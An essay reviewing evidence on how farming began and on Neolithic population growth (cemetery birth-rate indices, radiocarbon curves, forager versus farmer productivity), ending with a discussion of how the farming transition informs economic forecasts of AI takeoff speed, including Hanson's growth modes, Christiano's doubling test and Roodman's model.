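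The weakest part of the theory is the claim that farming was compulsory in "the long run". People in eastern North America began farming more than 6,000 years after the climate settled, and those in California and Australia had not taken it up when Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues suggest plausible reasons for such delays, including unsuitable wild plants, disease and social customs that were slow to change. But because "the long run" has no deadline, a region that started late or never started can hardly count against the theory. The claim that farming was impossible during the Ice Age is easier to test, because evidence of one farming society from 20,000 years ago would refute it.

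Local changes in climate may have affected when people started farming, but not always in the same direction. Fuller and colleagues note that people began cultivating maize and Chinese millet as conditions improved, whereas people in the Sahel and southern India took up crops shortly after their regions became drier.

### Repeated origins and speed

Farming began independently in several places, which suggests that it did not depend on one lucky invention. The people who began it also lived in different ways. The first rice growers on the Yangtze may already have lived in permanent settlements, while the first cultivators in Mexico and New Guinea moved around, and people there did not settle down until thousands of years later.

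Farming could begin in several places at around the same time and still develop slowly in each. Wheat, barley and rice all changed slowly, despite their separate origins. Fuller and colleagues did find one much faster change: einkorn grains on Cyprus increased in size about ten times as fast as those on the mainland, possibly because the island's crop was cut off from wild einkorn. If so, crops elsewhere changed slowly partly because they mixed with their wild relatives, and farmers could have avoided that delay by carrying seed beyond the wild plants' range.

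In parts of the Great Basin of the western United States, farming spread about 1,000 years ago, but people later went back to hunting and gathering. Richerson and colleagues consider such reversals rare, but they think the length of any stage on the way to farming could differ by several thousand years between regions. The climate settled much faster, so if it was the trigger, the response to an abrupt change was slow and very uneven.

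## Whether population jumped when farming began

Evidence from cemeteries suggests that women had more children after farming arrived, and farmers lived at much higher densities than foragers. The evidence that population then kept growing faster is much weaker. In Europe, the number of farmers roughly doubled in the first four centuries and then fell for about eight centuries. Over that whole period, the farming population grew no faster than the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado had grown.

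### Why young skeletons point to more births

The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel estimated ancient birth rates from the ages at death of skeletons in cemeteries. His index is the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 divided by the number aged 5 and over. It leaves out children under 5 because cemeteries usually contain too few of them.

A high share of young skeletons mostly reflects a high birth rate rather than early death. Suppose births rise by 1% a year while the risk of dying at each age stays the same. A child who dies at 11 and an adult who dies at 45 in the same year were born 34 years apart, and about 29% fewer people were born in the adult's birth year. Burials therefore include fewer adults per child than in a population of constant size. If the young made up 20% of burials without growth, they would make up about 26% with it. If life instead becomes more dangerous at every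 age, more children and more adults die, and the ratio changes less. *Expected palaeoanthropological and archaeological signal from a Neolithic demographic transition* (Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz, 2004) describes simulations based on 45 pre-industrial life tables, in which the share of young skeletons followed the birth rate closely and had no relationship with life expectancy.

Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz dated each cemetery relative to the local arrival of farming, so that quick local changes would not be blurred. They began with 68 European cemeteries and dropped those with fewer than 50 skeletons, which seemed to contain too many young people. In the remaining 36, the share of young people rose from 16% to 27% within about 500 years of farming's arrival. But only three of these cemeteries belonged to foragers, so the starting level is uncertain. Across all 68 cemeteries, the rise begins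 about 200 years before farming arrived and continues for 1,000 years afterward.

*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) repeated the analysis with 101 cemeteries and found medians of 16% for foragers and 27% for farmers, with a rise lasting about 720 years. But the contrast is much smaller in a wider collection of nearly 20,000 skeletons, presented in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition* (Bocquet-Appel, 2008). There, the young make up 22% of the dead in 25 cemeteries of mobile foragers and 25% in 105 cemeteries of farmers. The difference is statistically significant, but the European figures may exaggerate its size because so few forager cemeteries survive in Europe.

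In the Levant, where people developed farming themselves, Bocquet-Appel describes a much slower shift, lasting about 3,000 years.

### More births and more deaths

Bocquet-Appel gave the name "Neolithic demographic transition" to this rise in births and the rise in deaths that he thinks followed. He estimated from 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere that the birth rate rose from about 40 to 53 per 1,000 people over a thousand years. His *When the world's population took off* puts the increase at two births per woman.

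He thinks the main cause was that mothers had more energy to spare. A nursing mother generally becomes fertile again after three or four months of taking in more energy than she uses. Women in villages carried their children shorter distances and ate more cereals, so they would have reached that point sooner. Among the Nunamiut of Alaska, births surged within a generation when they settled between 1950 and 1965. They ate imported cereals but did not become farmers, which suggests that settling and diet can raise births without farming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in the U.S. Southwest* (Kohler, Glaude and colleagues, 2008) likewise finds that the transition there came at about the same time as the first villages.

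Skeletons' ages do not reveal the death rate, so they can't show how fast the population grew. If births had reached 53 per 1,000 while deaths stayed at 40, the population would have grown by 1.3% a year, and a village of 200 people would have had about 80 million descendants after a thousand years. Deaths must therefore have risen almost as much as births. Bocquet-Appel blames dirty water, crowding and diseases from animals, and estimates that life expectancy at birth fell from about 25 years to 18.

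He estimates the resulting growth at 0.1 to 0.2% a year, but he bases this mainly on the typical rate for pre-industrial populations, and the cemetery data do not measure it. He also accepts that new diseases could account for the many children in early farmers' graves. An illness that killed mainly people aged 5 to 19 would raise the index without any extra births.

### Turning dates into population curves

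Archaeologists have far more radiocarbon dates than cemeteries, and they use the dates as a guide to past population. More people leave more charcoal, bones and rubbish, so a century with more people should produce more dated samples. Each calibrated date is a range of possible years, with a probability for each year. Researchers add up these probabilities for all the samples from a region. The resulting curve shows relative changes in population, not the number of people.

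Uneven digging is a source of error, since a famous monument may have fifty dates and an ordinary farm only one. Downey and colleagues therefore grouped each site's dates into phases of up to 200 years and counted each phase once. This stops one site from dominating the curve, but it doesn't help if archaeologists have looked harder for the first farmers than for the last foragers.

Older remains have also had longer to erode. Researchers commonly correct for this by assuming that a site from 13,000 years ago is less than half as likely to survive as one from 6,000 years ago. An uncorrected curve covering those 7,000 years would show extra growth of about 0.012% a year. That error would be small for a modern population, but it is more than a quarter of the growth rate some researchers find for prehistoric ones.

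Calibration produces false spikes for periods when the amount of carbon-14 in the air changed quickly. To identify these spikes, researchers simulate dates from a smoothly growing population, calibrate them the same way, and repeat this many times. They trust only the bumps in the real curve that are larger than those in the simulations.

The hardest error to correct arises because farmers and foragers lived differently. A large village and a small camp can each count as one site, although Downey and colleagues estimate that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a foraging one. Foragers who moved several times a year could also leave several camps for each village that farmers left. Both effects make the population increase at the start of farming look too small. But farmers' houses and ditches are easier to find than foragers' huts, which makes the increase look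 too large.

### The same slow growth for foragers and farmers

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year. At that rate, it would double about every 1,700 years and grow roughly 18-fold over the 7,000 years.

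Other teams' curves gave similar long-run rates for Australia, for North America as a whole and for Europe. Europeans were farming or taking up farming during the period, so Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised long-run growth. They also calculated that, with the death rates of recent foragers, growth of 0.04% a year requires 4.11 births per woman, and 4.15 births would double that rate. If farming added two births per woman, more deaths must have cancelled nearly all of the increase.

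The European rate seems to come from a single growth curve for the period from 10,000 to 4,000 years ago, which begins about 2,500 years before farmers reached central Europe. A rate averaged over foragers and farmers would hide any change in growth between them.

Zahid and colleagues also found the same rate in estimates of world population that do not use radiocarbon. But Tallavaara and Jørgensen (*Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, 2020) point out that such estimates usually rest on assumptions for prehistory, so the agreement adds little evidence.

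Tallavaara and Jørgensen also question what the radiocarbon curves measure. Recorded populations of foragers have often grown by 1 to 3% a year, including the Hadza of Tanzania at 1.6% and the Ache of Paraguay at 2%. Even at 1%, a hundred people would become billions in under 2,000 years, so periods of growth must have alternated with crashes. To test whether radiocarbon dates would show these swings, Tallavaara and Jørgensen drew 5,000 dates from a simulated population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. The swings mostly disappeared from the resulting curve, which followed the average number of people the land could feed.

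This makes the figure of 4.11 births per woman doubtful, because growth over thousands of years may be a poor guide to births and deaths in any generation. It matters less when comparing long-run growth, which averages over good and bad periods. But, as Childe argued, farmers can clear more land, while foragers are limited by the supply of wild food. In Wyoming and Colorado the population levelled off after about 6,000 years ago and then fell, although the population of North America as a whole did not. Similar growth rates over a few thousand years therefore do not imply that foragers could have kept pace with farmers indefinitely.

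### Booms and busts in Europe

An average over several thousand years can also hide a surge that lasted a few centuries. Downey and colleagues looked for such a surge in 8,023 dates from 24 European regions, again counting time from the local arrival of farming. The farming population grew by 0.172% a year for 420 years, then shrank by 0.024% a year for about 840.

The population roughly doubled during the boom and lost about a fifth during the bust. After 1,260 years it was about 65% larger than at the start, an average growth rate of 0.04% a year. The match with the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado is probably partly luck, since the result depends on where the cycle ends. Even so, it shows that a real surge can have almost no visible effect on the long-run growth rate.

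In 2013, a team led by the archaeologist Stephen Shennan found significant population booms in ten of twelve regions of western Europe. Downey and colleagues note that in some regions, such as Britain, the later decline approached the 30 to 60% that historians estimate for the Black Death. Shennan's team found little connection with climate and suggested that farmers might have exhausted the soil or outgrown their food supply. A more recent study, *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, does link population cycles to climate.

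Some researchers doubt that the busts happened. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds that population declined later in south-eastern Europe than Bocquet-Appel thought, and did not fall steeply in central Europe or southern Scandinavia. It dates a major population increase to the late fourth and early third millennia BC, and connects it with wheeled transport and better ploughing. If this is right, much of the growth came from technology that farmers adopted long after they began farming.

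Pollen from southern Scandinavia gives the opposite impression. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that forest regrowth peaked around 3100 BC in southern Sweden and between 3000 and 2800 BC on Zealand, which suggests that people were abandoning fields and pastures. The same study finds a population collapse in the Paris Basin, where the forest recovered between 2900 and 2500 BC. This collapse came more than two thousand years after farmers arrived, so it can't have been the end of their first boom.

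Population also surged elsewhere after farming arrived. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds a marked increase in the central Mediterranean from about 8,100 years ago, with a peak 600 years later. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, population growth changed considerably about a century after the first rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. These growth estimates are higher than those from other regions partly because they cover a short period, according to the paper.

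### Less food for an hour's work

The economists Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, think early farming produced less food than foraging for the same work. If so, a population surge is harder to explain. They use a comparison of 15 crops similar to the earliest ones, grown without animals to pull a plough, with the wild foods of five recent foraging populations. When processing time is counted, the crops yielded on average 63% as many calories per hour of work as the wild foods. Allowing for the risk of a bad harvest or the long wait for food lowers the figure to just under 60%.

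Five populations is a small sample, and no one can measure how productive foragers were 11,000 years ago. But Bowles and Choi point out that recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want, so the comparison may understate what earlier foragers could gather. Averages can still mislead, because an hour spent sowing the best patch of ground could yield more than an hour spent on the least rewarding wild food, even if farming was worse overall. Bowles and Choi accept this, but argue that most groups would then have farmed a little, and that most did not. In Mexico, however, people mixed farming and foraging for a long time, which suggests that at least some groups did farm a little.

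Farming's advantage was that it needed less land to feed a family. One hectare of early European wheat could supply over two-thirds of the calories that a family of five needed. The foragers Bowles and Choi use for comparison ranged over about 60 square kilometres (6,000 hectares) per family of five. Foragers do not harvest every hectare they cross, but the gap is large enough that higher population densities under farming are unsurprising.

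Bowles and Choi use private property to explain why people with plenty of land would take up farming, which saves land. Foragers usually share large catches. Under the same rules, a family that planted a field would have to share the harvest with people who had not helped. The family couldn't solve this by declaring the field its own, because ownership works only if enough others respect it. Bowles and Choi suggest that people in a few settled foraging groups already owned houses and stores privately. Crops suited these groups because a field is easier to mark and defend than scattered wild food.

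One model has two stable ways of life, foraging with sharing and farming with private property, so a group that left one would tend to move to the other. This would explain why farming began in so few places, although private property is hard to detect before writing. The evidence cited for the model comes from 870 recent small-scale societies. About 23% got no more than 15% of their food from farming, and another 23% got at least 85% from it, whereas an even spread would have put 15% of societies in each range. About 21% got between 35% and 65% of their food from farming, compared with 30% under an even spread. Societies do cluster at the extremes, but not strongly enough to show that mixed economies were rare or brief.

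Bowles and Choi also argue that growing populations did not push people into farming. They cite cemetery studies by Bocquet-Appel and others, which suggest that farming followed almost 800 years of stationary or falling population in the Levant, and longer declines in Europe and North America. The small number of forager cemeteries makes this uncertain. In Europe, Downey and colleagues found no clear population trend in the cemetery data from before farming, and their radiocarbon dates imply that the forager population was rising slowly.

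Eastern North America fits the claim even less well. Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding's analysis of more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates. The population there nearly doubled around 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before people domesticated local plants. Domestication can't have caused growth that came before it, though this doesn't prove that crowding caused domestication.

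### A higher level or faster growth?

A population can surge without its long-run growth rate changing. Suppose a population is growing by 0.04% a year when farming lets its area support four times as many people, and it takes 500 years to reach the new limit. It grows by about 0.28% a year during that time, then returns to its old rate. Growth measured over only those 500 years is seven times the old rate, but over 10,000 years the main effect of farming is a larger population. Europe's boom and bust looks more like this than like a permanent acceleration.

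Genetic studies can look for growth over longer periods. Many use mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. When a population expands, more maternal lines survive, so the family tree has many branches from around the same time. Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain used this method in 2011 to study Europe, Africa and Southeast Asia, and concluded that populations had expanded rapidly after farming began. Hawks's *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* places this growth after an earlier expansion that began more than 30,000 years ago. Discover Magazine cautions that mitochondrial DNA is especially prone to chance effects, which can eventually obscure older events.

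A study of more than 900 mitochondrial genomes by Li Jin and colleagues suggests that populations began expanding before farming reached Europe. Asia Research News reports that the expansions may have begun 15,000 to 11,000 years ago in Africa, 12,000 to 8,000 years ago in the Americas and about 13,000 years ago in Europe, more than 4,000 years before the first farmers arrived there. Genetic dates depend on estimated mutation rates and can be off by thousands of years, but these results are consistent with population growth that began as the Ice Age ended and continued under farming.

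Population growth must have accelerated at some point. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate of about 5 million people at the end of the Ice Age. Even if our species had begun with two people 300,000 years ago, it would have needed average growth of only 0.005% a year to reach that number. That is an eighth of the 0.04% rate that Zahid and colleagues find for later millennia. Changing the estimate of 5 million severalfold would make little difference to the average rate.

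This comparison doesn't show when growth sped up, or whether it did so in one step or gradually. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew at the faster rate without farming, though its ancestors had only recently reached the Americas and still had empty land to fill. Australia is a better test, because people had lived there for tens of thousands of years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen's comparison includes a radiocarbon curve for Australia's last 5,000 years, which also gives growth of about 0.04% a year, though Australia's people remained foragers until Europeans arrived.

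## The farming transition in forecasts of AI takeoff

In Robin Hanson's model of economic history, farming took over from foraging in about 2,400 years, or roughly 1% of the time foragers needed to double their output. An AI takeoff equally sudden by that measure would last about two months. The 1% depends mostly on how slowly the forager population grew, which Hanson estimated from three rough guesses at ancient populations.

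AI takeoff is the transition from AI that has modest influence on the world to AI that transforms it. Forecasters disagree about whether it will take days, years or decades. They look to the transition to farming because it and the Industrial Revolution are the only two large accelerations in most histories of the world economy.

### Three growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 2 million BC to about AD 2000. The fitted values here come from his May 2000 revision. He calls each long period of steady exponential growth a growth mode. A new mode starts as a small part of the economy that is already growing faster than the rest. It barely affects total output until it has become a large part of the economy.

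To combine an old mode of size *x* with a new one of size *y*, Hanson uses this formula for total output, *C*:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number *a* sets how sharply one mode gives way to the other. When *a* is 1, the total is *x* + *y*. When *a* is very large, the total equals whichever mode is bigger, so growth switches instantly from one rate to the other. When *a* is close to 0, the change is extremely drawn out.

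| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson calls the farming transition "sharp". He thinks a high *a* makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The transition to industry was smoother because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farmers with better tools. That transition may also be unfinished. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson notes that world output has been doubling about every 15 years and thinks the doubling time is still slowly falling towards six years.

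The modes are hard to match with actual parts of the economy. When two modes are the same size, the formula makes the total 2^(1/a) times the size of either one, which is 1.3 times for hunting and farming but about 1,600 times for farming and industry.

Hanson's model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best smoothly accelerating curve he tried. But the model has eight adjustable numbers and the smooth curve has three, so the model should fit better even if history had no distinct growth modes.

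### Why the transition takes 2,400 years

In this model, the whole economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. If the new mode's weight is *w*, then *w*/(1 − *w*) equals (*y*/*x*)^*a*. This ratio grows exponentially, as the ratio of tough to shattering wheat does under steady selection. It has to rise 81-fold for *w* to go from 10% to 90%.

Farming grows by 0.0763% a year and hunting by 0.0003%, a difference of 0.076 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by 2.4 gives about 0.182% a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.39, by 0.00182 gives a transition of about 2,400 years. If the two modes simply added together, with *a* at 1, the transition would take about 5,800 years.

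In those 2,400 years, output could double about 2.6 times at farming's growth rate, but would complete about 1% of a doubling at hunting's. The transition therefore looks fairly gradual compared with farming's doubling time and almost instantaneous compared with hunting's.

The model's transition runs from about 6060 to 3650 BC. Before it began, people in parts of Southwest Asia already depended on farming, and barley's slow loss of shattering was complete. When it ended, farmers had only recently settled Denmark and Britain. The model dates the growth of farming's share of the world total, which came mostly from farmers multiplying and spreading.

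Measuring the transition from a weight of 10% also leaves out much of the acceleration. Farming grows about 250 times as fast as hunting, so total growth is already 25 times the foragers' rate by then. It first reaches twice their rate around 7900 BC, about 4,200 years before the weight reaches 90%. The period between that doubling and the 10% weight matters for early warning of an AI takeoff, because growth is still tiny but no longer normal.

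### What the model would mean for AI

Suppose the world economy doubles every 15 years and AI starts a new growth mode in which output doubles either every year or every two weeks. The length of the transition to that mode depends on which feature of the farming transition also applies to AI.

| What stays the same | New mode doubles every year | New mode doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Farming's length in years | 2,400 years | 2,400 years |
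| Farming's share of an old doubling (1%) | 2 months | 2 months |
| Farming's number of new doublings (2.6) | 2.6 years | 5 weeks |
| Industry's number of new doublings (68) | 68 years | 2.6 years |

Hanson's formula supports measuring a transition's length in doubling times of the new growth mode, because the old growth rate hardly affects the length when the new mode is much faster. The transition to farming took 1% of the old doubling time because the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy. A two-month AI takeoff therefore requires AI to speed up growth about 250-fold as well, to a doubling time of about three weeks. The model doesn't produce a two-month takeoff if AI doubles the economy only once a year.

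The last row of the table uses the industrial transition, which by the same calculation lasts about 430 years, or 68 industrial doubling times and nearly half of a farming doubling time. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson has described the transitions between modes as similarly sudden. They are similar in that each took less than one doubling time of the old mode, but his fitted values of *a* differ by a factor of about 25. With only two economic transitions to learn from, a forecaster has little reason to prefer the farming one.

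Hanson predicts the next mode's speed by assuming that its jump in growth rate will resemble an earlier one. This gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which jump is used. He calls the estimate "remarkably precise", although one of the three jumps compares different quantities, the growth of animal brains and the growth of human output. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, and gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

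Hanson later worded the forecast more cautiously. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In a later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote that it "could see" one, with a doubling time of about two weeks or less. His abstract for that version still contrasts a sharp farming transition with a smoother industrial one, and describes the evidence as only "weakly" suggesting a new mode.

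### Where the prehistoric figures come from

Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad De Long, who in 1998 estimated world output back to 1 million BC. De Long took his early population figures from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer had used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for dates from 10,000 BC, and a 1960 article by Edward Deevey for three earlier dates.

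De Long estimated prehistoric income per person from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to prehistory. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that it holds there, because people in the nineteenth century were escaping the conditions that had kept earlier populations close to subsistence. The choice has a modest effect, since population growth of 0.07% a year adds about $80 to a yearly income of roughly $400. The resulting estimates of prehistoric output therefore closely follow population, but slightly exaggerate any acceleration.

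David Roodman also wrote a less technical account for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In it, he quotes McEvedy and Jones on their early population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other authors' estimates rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that these authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. A database built for climate modelling gives a margin of error of ±100% for world population in 10,000 BC and ±75% for AD 1.

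Hanson replaced Deevey's figures for the period before 10,000 BC with an estimate of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC, from a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues, and one of half a million around 750,000 BC, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Together with McEvedy and Jones's 4 million for 10,000 BC, these imply 8.6 doublings in about 2 million years, or one every 230,000 years. That is almost exactly Hanson's doubling time for hunting, so these three figures determine his hunting rate.

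Roodman found problems with both replacements. The genetic estimate covers only our ancestors, and other people may have been alive at the time. Weiss multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman asked him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. If the larger total is right, the foraging population shrank between 750,000 years ago and 10,000 BC. But the mistake may well be in the density, because half a million people in the same area would be 0.014 per square kilometre, close to the 0.012 that Deevey used for 300,000 BC.

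Even with perfect figures, an average over 2 million years would be a poor guide to growth just before farming. Hanson has foragers growing by 0.0003% a year, but the radiocarbon curves for Wyoming, Colorado and Australia suggest about 0.04%, or a doubling every 1,700 years. Putting that rate into Hanson's formula, with farming's rate and *a* unchanged, lengthens the transition to about 5,200 years. That is three foraging doubling times instead of 1% of one, and the growth rate would less than double between foraging and farming.

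The radiocarbon rates may not apply to the whole world, and they can't have lasted for much of our species' history. But if they are roughly right for the last foragers, much of the acceleration that Hanson attributes to farming had already happened.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that needs no theory of growth modes. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within four years before it ever doubles within a single year. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an 8-year doubling before a 2-year one. In general, the test is whether output ever doubles in *n* years without having already doubled in 4*n* years or less.

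AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies this test to an output series based mainly on De Long's. The Industrial Revolution passes, and only two periods seem to fail. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. AI Impacts considers the second case less clear because the records are sparse.

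The first case depends on the estimates for 3000 BC, 4000 BC and a few earlier dates. If the population in 4000 BC was 40% larger than the estimate, output grew by only 43% over the next thousand years. That error is well within the climate database's margin, which is about ±85% for 4000 BC. This interval would then not fail the test, though a longer one still might.

The second case depends on Deevey's estimate that the world's population was 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Growth from that figure to 4 million in 10,000 BC is only 20% in 15,000 years. Yet doubling within 24,000 years requires growth of just 0.003% a year, less than a tenth of the rate in the radiocarbon curves. If a forager population of roughly that size ever doubled that quickly as it spread into new continents, the precedent no longer holds.

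Hanson's fitted curve also fails the test. It doubles in the 1,500 years from about 5340 BC, after growing by only 18% over the previous 6,000 years. This result is not independent evidence, because he fitted the curve to much the same numbers.

Christiano meant his threshold to be faster than anything in history. He has since accepted that the shift to farming may have been about that abrupt, relative to the growth before it, though he expects better data to show a more gradual acceleration.

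For AI, the result depends on how fast the new sector grows. One reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI and human output are about equal. Over the previous four years, AI grows from almost nothing to half the economy, so total output has already more than doubled and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

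If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about an eighth as much as humans. With human output growing by 3% a year, the whole economy has grown by only about a quarter in the four years before that doubling begins. The takeoff is therefore fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate.

The original post makes the related point that AI could improve gradually for years and have little effect on output until it is close to transforming the economy. Farming is a reasonable precedent for this. People cultivated cereals for a very long time before farming could have had a visible effect on world population. A forecaster watching only total output would have missed most of the development of farming.

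### Was growth already accelerating?

Kremer explained the same history without a change of growth mode. More people come up with more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Growth therefore speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and the explanation doesn't need to treat farming as a special event.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little support in the data for a long acceleration in growth. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. When he fitted the population estimates up to 1700 anyway, he could not rule out steady exponential growth. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

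The same criticism undermines Hanson's farming mode, because its doubling time and value of *a* come from those estimates. Garfinkel suspects that growth before industry was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. But he finds it easy to believe that growth changed with farming, partly because people who move around can't accumulate much property or equipment.

Replying in the comments, Christiano agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration after that date. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but did not support jumps. Since 1500, when the data are better, growth has sped up in a way that three exponentials fit badly. A model with more adjustable numbers also needs better evidence, because most of the values those numbers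 could take are wrong.

Christiano was also suspicious of the regional radiocarbon curves that Garfinkel had examined. Two exponentials can usually fit a noisy curve, but the break between them fell at a different time in each region, and researchers tended to attribute it to the start of "intensive agriculture". Christiano asked whether that term meant anything other than the point when population began to rise, and Garfinkel wasn't sure. If it doesn't, the finding that intensive agriculture caused a surge in population is true by definition.

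However, the two were fairly close on farming. Christiano thought that the move from foraging to farming was the one change that seemed like it should cause a break. If foraged food stays roughly constant while farmed food doubles every 900 years, the total hardly changes for millennia. When farming supplies 1% of the food, it adds less than 0.001 percentage points to yearly growth in total food. By the time it supplies half, some 6,000 years later, it adds almost 0.04. The growth curve can therefore bend without a sudden invention, since farming has been growing at the same rate all along.

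Christiano thought AI could speed up growth in the same way. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth when it makes up a tenth of output, and about 10 points a year or two later. He thought this was still unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his own test, given realistic numbers and an AI sector that depends partly on the rest of the economy.

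This argument has the advantage of not depending on McEvedy and Jones's estimates. Any small sector that keeps growing much faster than the rest will eventually speed up total growth. But most sectors don't keep up their pace as they grow. Early farming populations in Europe surged for about four centuries and then went through a long decline, so even farming did not grow as steadily as in the example.

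### Continuous acceleration with random shocks

Roodman put Kremer's idea into a statistical model in which bigger economies tend to grow faster, but random shocks make growth depart from that trend. Without the shocks and a small decay term, the yearly growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power *B*. His preferred estimate of *B*, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time the economy doubles.

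AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a different method from Roodman's and finds a similar relationship, with growth rising with the size of the economy. Its result for De Long's series is equivalent to a *B* of 0.5 to 0.75. But both analyses rely on much the same estimates of prehistoric population, and AI Impacts adds that growth has fallen far behind the trend in the last half-century.

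Roodman's model predicts infinite output, with a median date of 2047. He does not take this literally, because natural resources are finite and the model assumes that people reinvest output instantly. That assumption may be close enough when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as accelerate.

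Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, describes the farming and industrial revolutions as "gentle ripples" around a straight line on a graph. The graph uses logarithmic scales and measures time backwards from 2047, which heavily compresses the distant past. Its data start in 10,000 BC, with no figure between then and 5000 BC, so it cannot show the slow growth of earlier foragers or the shape of the change to farming.

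Roodman tested how well the model predicts output at particular dates by fitting it only to earlier data and comparing each forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the industrial take-off was faster than continuous acceleration would suggest. Growth since 1990 has been slower than forecast. The test can't show whether the transition to farming also departed from the forecasts, because the fitting often fails for the earliest dates, which have too few data points before them.

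Roodman also fitted the model to a million years of data. Fitted this way, the model gives a 97.8% chance that the human economy, starting from its size in 1 million BC, never takes off. In a plot of 99 simulated histories, only one escapes decline. Roodman suggests that the appearance of language may have changed how growth works, which would justify leaving out everything before 10,000 BC. Someone who prefers growth modes could reply that such a change is what they mean by a new mode.

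Cold Takes points out that Hanson's and Roodman's extrapolations both predict a dramatic acceleration this century. They differ in how sudden it would be. In the simplified form of Roodman's model, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. After a 19-year doubling, the next four take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years. The economy therefore has a four-year doubling well before a one-year doubling, which passes Christiano's test. A new mode like Hanson's, with a doubling time of two weeks and farming's value of *a*, fails it.

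How abrupt the change looks may also depend on the scale at which it is viewed. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, describes the growth of technology as smooth over thousands of years but made up of separate improvements up close. The regional evidence for farming fits this fairly well, since villages could change quickly while the worldwide total of farming rose slowly.

### Slow transitions, each faster than the last

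In *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues that agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so AI will probably take decades. He still expects AI to bring a lot of growth eventually, perhaps more than 10% a year.

His main example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains. Two centuries after Newcomen, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods from the station. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to rearrange the whole building to benefit from giving each machine its own motor.

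Readers raised several objections in the comments on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, another posting of the essay. One reader accepted Crawford's figures but argued that they don't imply a slow AI transition. If farming took a couple of millennia and industry a couple of centuries, each transition was about ten times as fast as the last, and an AI transition would take about two decades. Most human work would then be economically worthless by the time a newborn finished graduate school. The transition after that might take only a few years.

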